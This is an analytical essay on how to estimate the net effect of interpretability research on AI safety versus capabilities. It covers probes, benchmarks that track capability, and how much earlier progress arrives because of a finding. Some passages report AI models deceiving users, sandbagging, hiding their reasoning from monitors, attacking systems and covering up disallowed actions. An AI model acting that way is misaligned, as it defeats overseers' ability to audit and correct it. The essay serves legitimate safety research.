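# Does interpretability research help AI safety more than it speeds up AI? How the net effect is estimated

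## Interpretability, capabilities and the question of net sign

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal workings. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers design a training process that adjusts the parameters until the network does well on its data. The resulting system, such as a chatbot, may work very well by methods that nobody wrote down. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers can, and almost always do, build such systems without understanding those methods.

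Interpretability research might make AI safer by helping people check what a system is doing and why. It might also bring more powerful AI sooner, because developers can use the same understanding to improve their designs. Researchers disagree about which effect is larger, and their answers bear on decisions such as whether safety-minded researchers should join the field and whether they should publish their findings.

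### What interpretability researchers do

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Much interpretability research consists of reading these numbers or changing them to see what happens.

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the activations to detect one concept or state. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to pick out prompts that ask Google's Gemini model for help with cyberattacks. In the plainest version the probe computes

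score = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ + b

where xⱼ is the list of activations for token j, n is the number of tokens, and w and b are values that training fits to prompts already labelled harmful or harmless. If the score passes a threshold, the system flags the prompt. This costs very little, because Gemini has to compute the activations anyway. When the researchers called in a full language model only where the probe was unsure, the pair did better on their tests than the language model alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the running cost. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, now runs misuse probes in the public version of Gemini. They have limits: probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the team redesigned them, and attackers who adapt to the defence still get through.

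A probe finds only the concept that somebody thought to look for. Researchers who want to know what else is in the activations run into an old difficulty, which is that one neuron often seems to do several unrelated jobs. The famous case is a neuron in an early image model, InceptionV1, that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition: a network with more concepts than neurons folds unrelated concepts together. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to unfold them. It turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of features z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from z. Training minimises

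‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt version and λ sets the price of using many features at once. If it works, "cat face" and "car front" end up as separate features that a person can read.

Researchers now disagree about whether the second network is needed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers misread the classic cases. He thinks the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that both images share. He also reports that ordinary architectural improvements, with no change in model size or training data, make 99 to 100 per cent of last-layer neurons easy to interpret. Others are unpersuaded. According to an October 2026 Newsroom America report, Chris Potts of Stanford regards the essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers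 understand less than 0.01 per cent of a top model's workings.

Circuit analysis is more ambitious. It seeks the actual algorithm that a network runs, and this is what the word "mechanistic" in "mechanistic interpretability" refers to. The standard example, which Sharkey and colleagues cite, is a small transformer (the architecture behind modern language models) that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial. A person adds and then subtracts twelve. The network instead treats each number as a rotation around a circle. For a circle with p positions it takes a frequency w = 2πk/p, k being a whole number, and combines two rotations by the school identity

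cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

The network does this at several frequencies and picks the answer whose rotation fits best. Researchers worked this out only by reverse-engineering the trained network.

Another circuit in transformers, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If a text has mentioned "Marie Curie" and reaches "Marie" again, the induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Curie". Induction heads appear during training as the model gets better at learning from examples in its prompt, so they are evidence about where this useful ability comes from.

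### General capabilities and their side effects

General capabilities are broadly useful abilities such as prediction, reasoning, planning and efficiency, as opposed to safety properties such as honesty. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, describe them as accuracy, decision-making and reasoning on typical tasks. Their checklist for researchers, reproduced in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023), also counts helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions as general capabilities, though many people would class both as good behaviour. Anyone who draws the line elsewhere will find a different balance between safety and capabilities in the same research.

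A capability externality is a gain in general capabilities that research aimed at safety causes as a side effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika give truthfulness as an example. A model can become more truthful by being more honest, by judging its own confidence better, or by knowing more, and knowing more is a general capability. They do not consider capabilities bad in themselves. A more capable model may avoid accidents that a weaker one would cause, but it may also do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it. Externalities are a worry mostly because of acceleration, which leaves less time to prepare. Acceleration means how much earlier a given level of AI capability arrives because of some piece of work.

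### From differential technological development to differential progress

The idea of weighing one kind of progress against another goes back to *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's survey of threats to humanity's survival. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and that for some technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. Governments and funders can still influence how fast technologies arrive, and in what order. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. For example, vaccines should come before biological weapons, and defences against self-replicating nanomachines should come before the machines. He considered developments that help attackers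 and defenders equally to be neutral for security, unless responsible countries did the work.

In the same 2002 passage, Bostrom listed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies especially worth promoting, because it could help with the other dangers and humanity would have to face its risks eventually anyway. So the principle alone does not settle whether faster AI is harmful. Most people who worry about capability externalities have added the premise that it is.

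Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) returned to the principle and emphasised the relative speed of different technologies. *Differential technology development* (2022), by Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs and three co-authors, was the first attempt at a full academic treatment. It sorts the technologies worth advancing into defensive ones, which protect against another technology, safety ones, which make the risky technology itself less risky, and substitutes, which do a similar job with less danger. Its model case is low-emission energy. Sandbrink and colleagues add that the principle can be applied only if somebody can foresee a technology's effects and somebody can change its timing, and they think both are sometimes possible. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), kept the argument under a new name.

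Interpretability fits the "safety" category if it fits any, but it is more a body of knowledge and methods than a device. In their note announcing the 2022 draft, Sandbrink and colleagues saw merit in defining technology broadly enough to include methods and institutions, and they considered "differential progress" as a title. That broader term suits research better. Differential progress means advancing protective technology relative to dangerous technology, whatever the overall speed. The net sign of a body of research is positive if its safety gains outweigh its capability externalities.

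### How interpretability could raise capabilities

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan separated three routes in a 2023 post on whether researchers should publish mechanistic interpretability work.

One way interpretability could speed up AI is through direct insight, where an attempt to make a network easier to read also makes it more capable. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no case in which this had happened. Their closest example was a change to the transformer that made its neurons easier to read with almost no loss of performance, which is a gain for safety but not for capabilities. McKernon and Shovelain (2023), in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, give as an example DeepMind's Chinchilla result on how large a model should be for a given amount of computing power. But that result came from training many models of different sizes and comparing their performance, without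 studying their internal workings, so it should not count as a capability gain from interpretability.

Interpretability findings can also speed up AI by giving other people the starting point for a better design. Hobbhahn and Chan had two such cases, both papers whose authors confirmed that the work on induction heads was a core motivation. The usual examples are the language-model architectures H3 and Hyena.

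The remaining route is through tools that speed up iteration. A developer who can reliably check whether a network has learned a concept, and which circuit is responsible, needs fewer rounds of trial and error to train it. Sharkey and colleagues openly list further goals for the field: skipping computations that do not affect the output, choosing better training data, and retraining only the components that a task needs. Much of this has yet to be achieved. Hobbhahn and Chan also pointed out that most past capability advances came from high-level ideas and trial and error, with little detailed understanding of networks.

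### How it could improve safety

Auditing means examining a model for dangerous tendencies, usually before release. Behavioural tests can miss a model that deceives its users or deliberately underperforms, but its activations may reveal that it is doing so. Sharkey and colleagues think even shallow, correlational readings could be useful, since a false alarm can still show an auditor where to look. Developers have begun to bring in outsiders for this work. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four organisations that would independently evaluate its models' alignment (whether they pursue what their developers intend), safeguards and monitoring systems.

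Monitoring does the same job continuously while a model is in use. The Gemini probes are an example. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but this method has become less dependable, which strengthens the case for monitoring activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

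Interpretability can also help explain failures after they happen. Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, describes investigations into models that attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions. Such investigations often depend on knowing what was going on inside the model when it acted. OpenAI had a similar need. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke repeatedly with Goodfire while their staff were trying to learn how the company's own AI had caused security breaches.

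Researchers also hope to steer models by editing their activations and to predict behaviour in situations that no test covers. In early 2025 Sharkey and colleagues still judged that interpretability had produced few tools that made leading systems safer in the real world. The Gemini probes have since improved that record, but probes are the least ambitious tool in the field, and their success is weak evidence that recovering whole algorithms is worthwhile. The large teams have reached a similar conclusion. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could address directly, and Lindsey describes a comparable shift at Anthropic. An assessment of interpretability research from 2023 may therefore not apply to the research being done in 2026.

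### Why the sign is in dispute

Both sets of routes start from an understanding of how a network works. Sharkey and colleagues define this understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach other practical goals, including more precise control and improved design. A recent project shows how hard it is to separate safety uses from capability uses. *How Goodfire used Ai2's open post-training stack to trace unwanted model behavior* (Ai2, 2026) describes how Goodfire traced a model's unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested fixes that preserved the broader capability gains. This is safety work because it removes a fault, but it is also a better way of choosing training data, which any developer would want.

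Hobbhahn and Chan suspected that interpretability's potential for capabilities grows in proportion to its usefulness for alignment. If so, the small number of capability gains so far is weak reassurance, because it may only mean that the tools are still poor. But proportional growth would not in itself make the net effect negative. Let S be the safety gain from some research, A the acceleration it causes, and X the exchange rate, meaning the safety progress needed to offset one unit of acceleration. The net effect is S − X·A. If better tools double both S and A, they double the net effect without changing its sign.

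Informed people disagree about the net effect. By 2019, Chris Olah, a founder of the field, thought the benefits would probably outweigh the harms. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom McKernon and Shovelain quote, expects a successful field to find serious capability improvements before it delivers safety. The net effect also depends on the type of research. McKernon and Shovelain see little danger in a close study of modular arithmetic but considerable danger in tools that would let an AI system interpret and improve itself, so calling the whole field net positive or net negative averages over very different projects.

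An estimate of that average has several terms. The scoring rule sets how to measure safety and capability gains and how to trade one against the other. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work, which matters wherever other people were close to the same insight. Field size affects how much interpretability can add to either total. Timing covers when the benefits and costs arrive, and the movement of people covers where researchers come from and which jobs they take afterwards. Evidential value is what a finding is worth for its effect on beliefs and decisions, for example about how hard alignment is, apart from any tool it yields.

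## Scoring research by its ratio of safety to capability gains

Researchers can often improve a safety metric just by building a better model. Hendrycks and Mazeika thought such work deserves no special credit, because the same gain would have come anyway as the field advanced. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* proposes a test that excludes such work. The test is a natural starting point for scoring interpretability research, though it suits some kinds much better than others.

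### Movement off the trendline

For this test, the researcher measures how much a method improves a safety metric and how much it changes some correlate of general capabilities, such as reward in Atari games or accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs.

The main example is anomaly detection, in which a model has to notice inputs unlike those it was trained on. Researchers usually score it by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of anomalies that the detector catches against the share of ordinary inputs that it wrongly flags, for every possible threshold. The area under it has a simple meaning:

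AUROC = P(score of a random anomaly > score of a random ordinary input)

A detector that guesses gets 50 per cent, and a perfect one gets 100 per cent.

Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted AUROC for anomaly detection against ImageNet accuracy for ordinary image models and found that the two rise together, even though nobody designed the models to detect anomalies. Ordinary progress in classification would improve anomaly detection but not solve it, because the trendline reaches only about 88 per cent AUROC at perfect ImageNet accuracy. At that level, the detector would still rank about one in eight pairs of normal and anomalous images the wrong way round.

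Under the test, only movement off this line counts. If the line has slope b, and a method changes capability by Δc and the safety metric by Δs, one can write its differential gain as

D = Δs − b·Δc

Suppose b is 0.5. A method that adds 4 points of accuracy and 2 points of AUROC only moves the model along the line, so D is zero. If the method added 5 points of AUROC instead, D would be 3.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also offered a stricter standard for more cautious researchers, which is to avoid general capability gains almost entirely. The method with a D of 3 fails that standard because it makes the model 4 points more accurate. The choice of standard matters for interpretability, since a tool that helps developers understand their models may well improve both safety and capabilities.

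They expected some researchers to object that certain safety problems appear only in more capable systems, so somebody has to build those systems to study them. They answered that many neglected problems can be studied without more capable systems, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to advance capabilities.

### The X-Risk Sheets

An appendix to the paper turns the test into a form, the X-Risk Sheet, which researchers fill in about their own work ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Eight of its fifteen questions concern long-term effects, such as which hazards the work reduces and whether competition would push developers to drop the method. Six concern the balance between safety and capabilities, and the last leaves room for comments.

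In the part on balance, researchers explain why their work helps safety more than capabilities and describe one way it could do harm. They then tick boxes to show whether the work advances the usual tasks of capability research or helps research towards general abilities such as planning or data compression. Other boxes cover skills that go with general cognitive ability or education in people, and safety gains that come along with other capabilities. The form has no total score, and its designers warn that no single answer is decisive.

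Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in five sheets as examples, two of them for papers they had helped to write. One of those papers introduced Jiminy Cricket, a set of text adventure games with notes on the morality of each action. To run its experiments, the team had changed a popular software library so that the language model GPT-2 produced text faster. Hendrycks and Mazeika listed this change as a contribution to capabilities research but left the box for general abilities empty, reasoning that other tools already gave similar speed-ups.

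Another sheet covers adversarial training, which makes image models harder to fool by training them on deliberately distorted pictures. The original method lowers accuracy on normal pictures and requires more computation, so it does not appear to advance capabilities. Other researchers later found that a form of adversarial training improved the overall performance of language models. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention this but again leave the boxes empty, because the improvement was not part of the original paper. For a theoretical paper on why AI systems might seek power, they answer the question about possible harm with "N/A".

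These answers are reasonable, but they depend on judgements that no benchmark provides. The Jiminy Cricket answer depends on what other people would have done anyway, and the adversarial training answer depends on whether a paper should be judged at all by its later uses. Researchers who fill in the form about their own work also have an obvious stake in the result.

### Which safety benchmarks track capability

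The test needs a trendline relating each safety metric to capabilities. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), with Hendrycks as senior author, estimated this relationship for many safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing*. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as safety gains.

They began with twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and arranged the results in a table B with one row per model and one column per benchmark. After putting the columns on a common scale, they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. Writing PC₁ for these weights, the capability score of model i is

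capability score of i = (B·PC₁)ᵢ

They did this separately for 26 chat models and for 27 base models, which have not had the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. This one number accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation among the chat models and 78.3 per cent among the base models. Among chat models, the number ranged from −7.56 for the smallest version of Qwen-1.5 to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

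Ren and colleagues then ran safety benchmarks on the same models, adjusted every scale so that a higher score meant safer, and computed each benchmark's Spearman correlation with the capability score. Spearman's correlation compares two rankings, and ranges from 100 per cent if they agree completely to −100 per cent if one is the reverse of the other. The researchers treated anything below 40 per cent as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent among chat models, and the mathematics sections of the American SAT and ACT exams correlate at 81.5 per cent.

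Some of their results for chat models were:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
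| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capabilities. QuALITY was included because researchers use it to study how people might supervise models that know more than they do, but it is very nearly a capability test. Other benchmarks had a strong negative correlation with capabilities. Larger models know more about weapons and flatter their users more, so they score worse on these benchmarks. A developer cannot raise those scores by scaling up, which makes them harder to misuse as evidence of safety.

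The choice of metric can matter more than the property. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 per cent of the time when it claims 70 per cent confidence. One measure of this, the Brier score, correlated with accuracy at 95.5 per cent across chat models, while another, root mean square calibration error, correlated at only 20.1 per cent. The reason is in the algebra. If c is the model's stated confidence and p is how often it is right at that confidence, the Brier score breaks down into

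E[(p − c)²] + E[p(1 − p)]

and a lower total is better. Only the term on the left measures calibration. Take one model that always claims 70 per cent confidence and is right 70 per cent of the time, and another that does the same at 90 per cent. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.09, so the more accurate one looks safer.

The study has no figure for interpretability. Its authors left out transparency, the category to which interpretability belongs, because it had no well-established benchmarks.

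### What a correlation across models can show

A correlation across released models reflects how developers have built models so far. More capable models tend to be newer, and newer models have often had more safety training, which could produce a correlation even if capability itself did nothing for safety. If developers began removing weapons knowledge from their best models, the WMDP correlation would turn positive with no change to the benchmark. Whoever chooses the models can also raise or lower the correlation.

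Base models provide a partial check because they have had much less of this training. In base models, the correlation was −65.6 per cent for sycophancy, almost the same as in chat models, and 69.7 per cent for TruthfulQA, so later training cannot be the main explanation for those two results. But for human jailbreaks, the correlation was −79.2 per cent in base models and −31.4 per cent in chat models. On the ambiguous questions of BBQ, a test of social bias, it changed sign, from 30.8 to −37.3 per cent. Ren and colleagues accept that the correlations need to be reassessed regularly as training methods change.

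The samples are also small. Eight of the 26 chat models belong to the Qwen-1.5 family. Even if all 26 were independent, a measured correlation of 20 per cent would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −20 to 55 per cent. A sample this size can distinguish a correlation of 80 per cent from one of 20, but it cannot support a sharp cut-off at 40.

Later studies support the main idea but also show how fragile the numbers can be. The clearest support comes from Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) in *The MASK Benchmark*, another project from Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety. They asked models neutral questions to find out what they believed, then put them in situations that gave them a reason to say something else. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted the model's own belief, whether or not that belief was true. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power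 used in training (a correlation of 87.3 per cent) while honesty fell (−59.9 per cent), and a single "truthfulness" score would have mixed the two.

*PropensityBench* (2025) measures how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation. It reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's quality and its safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the strongest models and also among those most inclined to behave dangerously.

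The most cautionary results come from *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models and measured capability with two knowledge tests. Capability correlated at +0.60 with success on ordinary retail tasks, but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Expanding the set to 40 models weakened the second correlation to −0.16, though the uncertainty is large enough that the true correlation may not have changed.

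One of the four benchmarks, R-Judge, asks models to say whether records of an agent's actions are safe. Its headline score correlated at 0.76 with one of the knowledge tests. The share of harmless records that a model correctly called harmless correlated at only 0.16, though that correlation had been 0.85 when the researchers had tested just nine models. Whether a method beats the trendline may therefore depend on which models were used to fit the line. The headline score is also flawed because a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 real models.

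Judging a benchmark is also different from judging a piece of research that uses it. A high correlation means that scaling up is one way to raise the score, but a particular method may have raised it another way. For example, a researcher can legitimately use the Brier score to test a calibration method on one fixed model, since any change then comes from the method. *Safetywashing* gives reasons to doubt that the field will keep testing this way once a benchmark becomes popular, but that is a point about incentives. For a single project, a before-and-after measurement is better evidence than a correlation across other models.

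### A ratio or a difference

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's judgements of its answers), challenged the scoring rule in an online exchange with Hendrycks soon after ChatGPT appeared. He denied that research should be judged by its uplift ratio, the safety gain of a project divided by its capability gain. He proposed a difference instead, safety progress minus acceleration times the exchange rate:

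net value = S − X·A

His example compares two projects. The first yields 10 units of safety and 1 unit of capabilities, and the second yields 1 unit of safety and no capabilities. A unit of safety takes about as much labour to discover as a unit of capabilities. If a unit of capabilities counts as a unit of acceleration, the first project is worth 10 − X and the second is worth 1. The first project is better if X is below 9. If X is between 9 and 10, it still does some good, but less than the second, and if X is above 10, it does net harm.

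The uplift ratio gives a different ranking. It is 10 for the larger project and infinite for the smaller one, which has no capability gain. Someone who ranks by the ratio will choose the smaller project even if X is 0.1, which makes the larger project worth 9.9 and the smaller one worth 1.

Christiano is right about this. The ratio ignores the size of a project, and a rule that prefers a tiny clean gain to a large and slightly impure one will waste a lot of good research. But the ratio still has a use. The net value is positive exactly when

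S/A > X

so the ratio settles the sign of a project for anyone who knows X. It would also be the right way to rank projects if safety researchers had a fixed allowance of acceleration and wanted to buy as much safety with it as possible. Nobody has set such an allowance, and in practice the scarcer resource is usually researchers' time.

The trendline test and Christiano's formula are more compatible than the exchange suggests. Work that only moves a model along the trendline leaves AI no safer at any given level of capability, so one can set its S to zero however much the safety metric rises. D is therefore a way to measure S, and the formula then counts any acceleration against the work.

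The invented method has a D of 3 and raises accuracy by 4 points. If the field improves by 1 point a month and every developer adopts the method, those 4 points amount to at most about four months of acceleration. The net value is then 3 − 4X, where X is the harm from each month of acceleration, in points of AUROC. So although the method beats the trendline, its net value is positive only if X is below 0.75. Benchmarks can't measure X, which has to come from a view about how much harm a month of lost preparation does.

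The two men were fairly close on whether to build larger models sooner just to study their safety problems. Christiano had some sympathy for the view that researchers should not, since much of that work can wait until such models exist. But he objected to avoiding capability externalities indefinitely, because then nobody would ever do the work. He also thought that safety researchers speed up AI very little, and complained that he had seen no reasonable rough calculation showing otherwise.

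### What counts as a capability

People also disagreed about what to count as a capability gain in these formulas. Christiano pointed out that unreliability keeps companies from using AI in many products, so anything that makes models more robust, or stops them from confidently asserting falsehoods, has commercial value. He thought the same was often true of interpretability, especially work that substantially improves our understanding of what models are doing internally. If "capabilities" means anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term, then most attempts to solve a present-day safety problem have a capability externality, and he thought the case for avoiding externalities was especially weak under that definition.

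Hendrycks replied that he meant broadly useful abilities, which researchers can measure, rather than commercial value. ImageNet accuracy is the standard example in computer vision because it predicts performance on many other tasks, and methods for resisting adversarial attacks tend to lower it. If robustness research became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, he said, many capability researchers would take it up, and safety researchers should then work on something else. On this view, whether a topic counts as safety research depends on its results and can change.

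He granted that people are more likely to deploy systems that look safe, and that this could make dangers arrive sooner. But he considered this effect very small compared with that of direct work on capabilities. He also thought that worrying about every such effect goes too far, since the same reasoning would count against even talking about AI risk, which draws attention and investment to AI.

Hendrycks's narrower definition makes the test usable, and the MASK results show that his distinction between honesty and accuracy can be measured. But the quantity in the formula is acceleration, and money can cause that just as a better algorithm can, so commercial value can still contribute to it even if the definition of capabilities excludes commercial value. The size of that contribution is an empirical question, and the exchange contains no data on it.

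Reinforcement learning from human feedback is hard to score this way. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave it as an example of a safety goal with predictable capability externalities, because people prefer smarter models. They cited, among other papers, the one on InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, which Christiano co-authored. Critics say that this work made ChatGPT arrive far earlier, and that ChatGPT drew billions of dollars into AI. Christiano attributed much of the excitement to OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT free to the public. He noted that Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant much earlier and used it for research with almost no publicity. If he is right, the same research can speed up AI by very different amounts depending on what a company does with it, and a laboratory benchmark will not measure that difference.

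### Three pieces of interpretability under the test

Probes are the easiest case. For the probes that Google DeepMind uses to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, the safety metric is how many harmful requests the probe catches at a given rate of false alarms. The researcher should compare the probe with other monitors on the same model, since a better model might also be easier to probe. Capability is trivial to measure because the probe changes nothing in the model. Scores on mathematics or reasoning stay the same, so the probe passes even the strict standard. However, the test doesn't measure commercial effects, and a cheap, reliable monitor makes a product easier to sell.

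Activation steering changes the model's behaviour, so both measurements matter. One common recipe takes the average activations on honest answers, subtracts the average on dishonest ones, and adds the resulting direction v to the activations while the model runs:

x′ = x + αv

where α sets the strength. The MASK researchers tried methods from this family and found that they partly improved honesty. To apply the test, a researcher would measure honesty and general capabilities at several values of α and look for a setting that improves honesty without raising capabilities.

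MASK does not count an evasive answer as a lie, so a steering method that made the model dodge every awkward question would get a very high honesty score. That score would not show whether the model had become less useful, but a check on ordinary tasks might.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also say that researchers should measure whether a method *can be used* to increase general capabilities. Under this broad wording, researchers studying steering would have to look for directions that improve reasoning or planning, as well as test the honesty direction. If such directions exist, steering as a general technique may fail the check even though the honesty direction passes. It is then unclear whether a paper on steering should be scored on the honesty direction or on the general technique.

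The uplift ratio is hardest to apply to basic understanding. When researchers first described induction heads, for example, the finding did not alter any model or improve a safety benchmark. Its measured capability and safety gains would both have been zero, leaving the ratio undefined.

Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that successful transparency tools would let a person predict how a model will behave in various situations without testing it. A researcher could try scoring such predictions as a safety metric for interpretability research. This would work for findings that already support predictions about behaviour people care about. Finding a circuit that copies repeated words would score poorly, although later safety tools might depend on it.

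The capability side has the same difficulty. In the exchange with Christiano, Hendrycks called interpretability a reliably beneficial area because he could not name a leading model that it had made more accurate. That is evidence about direct gains, but any capability gain that the work on induction heads contributed to H3 and Hyena appears in the results of those later papers, not in the original ones. Under the rule that left the boxes empty on the adversarial training sheet, the work on induction heads would count as having no externality.

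The omission can count against interpretability, because the test also misses safety methods that other people build on a finding years later. It can score a method applied to a model today, but scoring an insight requires tracing it through later work and deciding how much of the result to credit to it. That depends on whether the later researchers would have had the same idea without it.

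## Whether others would have found the same insights anyway

A discovery should be credited or blamed only for how much earlier it came than it otherwise would have. Suppose a paper on how language models copy text leads one team to a faster architecture that another team would have found by trial and error a year later. The paper's only effect on capabilities is then that the design arrived a year earlier. Estimating such an effect requires knowing how much time a capability gain saves and how long other people would have needed to make it.

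### Turning efficiency into time

Researchers usually express better algorithms as savings in computing power. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is close to a threefold improvement each year. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, a finding that multiplies it by m is worth

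t = ln m / ln g

years of progress. With g at 3, a 2 per cent gain (m = 1.02) is worth about 6.6 days, and a tenfold gain is worth about 25 months. Few findings are that large. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a summary of the same study by the research group behind it, values the transformer at almost two years of progress and the Chinchilla result on model size at 8 to 16 months.

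Estimates of g vary widely. Anson Ho, the study's first author, no longer relies on the threefold figure. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), he guessed that progress was about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates to get about 2.5. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues for a much lower number in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer itself, have added only about 30 per cent a year since 2018. He attributes much of the rest to better training data and to engineering work whose gains eventually run out.

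| Growth in efficiency per year | Value of a 2% gain | Value of a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 28 days | 105 months |
| 2× | 10 days | 40 months |
| 3× | 6.6 days | 25 months |
| 10× | 3.1 days | 12 months |
| 50× | 1.8 days | 7 months |

When progress is slow, a given gain saves more time, because the field would need longer to match it by other means. An interpretability finding that improves an architecture falls in the category Byrnes measured, so 28 days may be a fairer estimate of the time it saves than 6.6 days.

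Any average is a poor guide to the value of small gains, though. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the switch from the LSTM, an older architecture, to the transformer alone accounted for 72 per cent of the efficiency gains they measured (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of computing power). Most of the remainder came from the Chinchilla correction. The value of a gain also depends on the size of the model. In their experiments, as Epoch AI reports them, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶, so testing an insight on a small model can give a badly wrong estimate of its value to a large one.

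The table also leaves out the growth of computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing power used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year. Combined with a threefold improvement in algorithms, "effective compute" grows fifteenfold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a more conservative estimate of about tenfold. At these rates, a 2 per cent gain brings a given level of capability forward by only about three days, and a tenfold gain by 10 to 12 months. These smaller figures better measure acceleration, because a company that missed the insight could reach the same capability by waiting for more chips. The 6.6 days measure how much algorithmic research the insight replaces.

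Either way, the effect lasts only until others catch up. If other people would have made the same gain L years later, then

acceleration ≤ min(t, L)

If a rival would have found the same insight six months later, finding it first can bring any level of capability forward by at most six months, even if the insight gives a tenfold gain. A 2 per cent gain found six months early would put AI only a few days ahead during those six months, and it would make no difference afterwards because the rival would have found it by then.

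That last step assumes that the lead has no lasting effect, which may be wrong if better AI speeds up AI research. Tadepalli models this feedback while holding computing power and human staff fixed. Progress became self-sustaining in 49 per cent of his simulations, though he warns against reading that share as a probability. If this feedback does occur, an early gain also speeds up later research, and part of the lead survives.

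Companies close gaps quickly once a rival has shown that something is possible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls about 60-fold a year. At that rate, a company with a tenth of the leader's training compute could match the leader's current capability in under seven months. But followers can read the leader's papers and train on its models' answers, so their speed is poor evidence of how long they would have taken to find the idea themselves.

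### Simultaneous discovery

Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. The sociologist Robert Merton called such cases "multiples" and argued in 1961 that they are the normal pattern in science. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes his hypothesis, which holds that discoveries made by only one person are the ones that need a special explanation. If Merton was right, the estimated effect of almost any individual finding deserves a heavy discount, because someone else would probably have made the same finding.

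In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) tested Merton's claim on far more than his 264 cases. They identified 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced an earlier work, meaning that later researchers tended to cite the new paper without its predecessor, and counted how many had displaced the same predecessor. Such groups were common enough for them to conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions, although a few predecessors had far more successors than Merton's mathematical model allows. But two papers can displace the same predecessor without containing the same finding, and a sample of successful papers cannot show how often nobody else would have made the same discovery.

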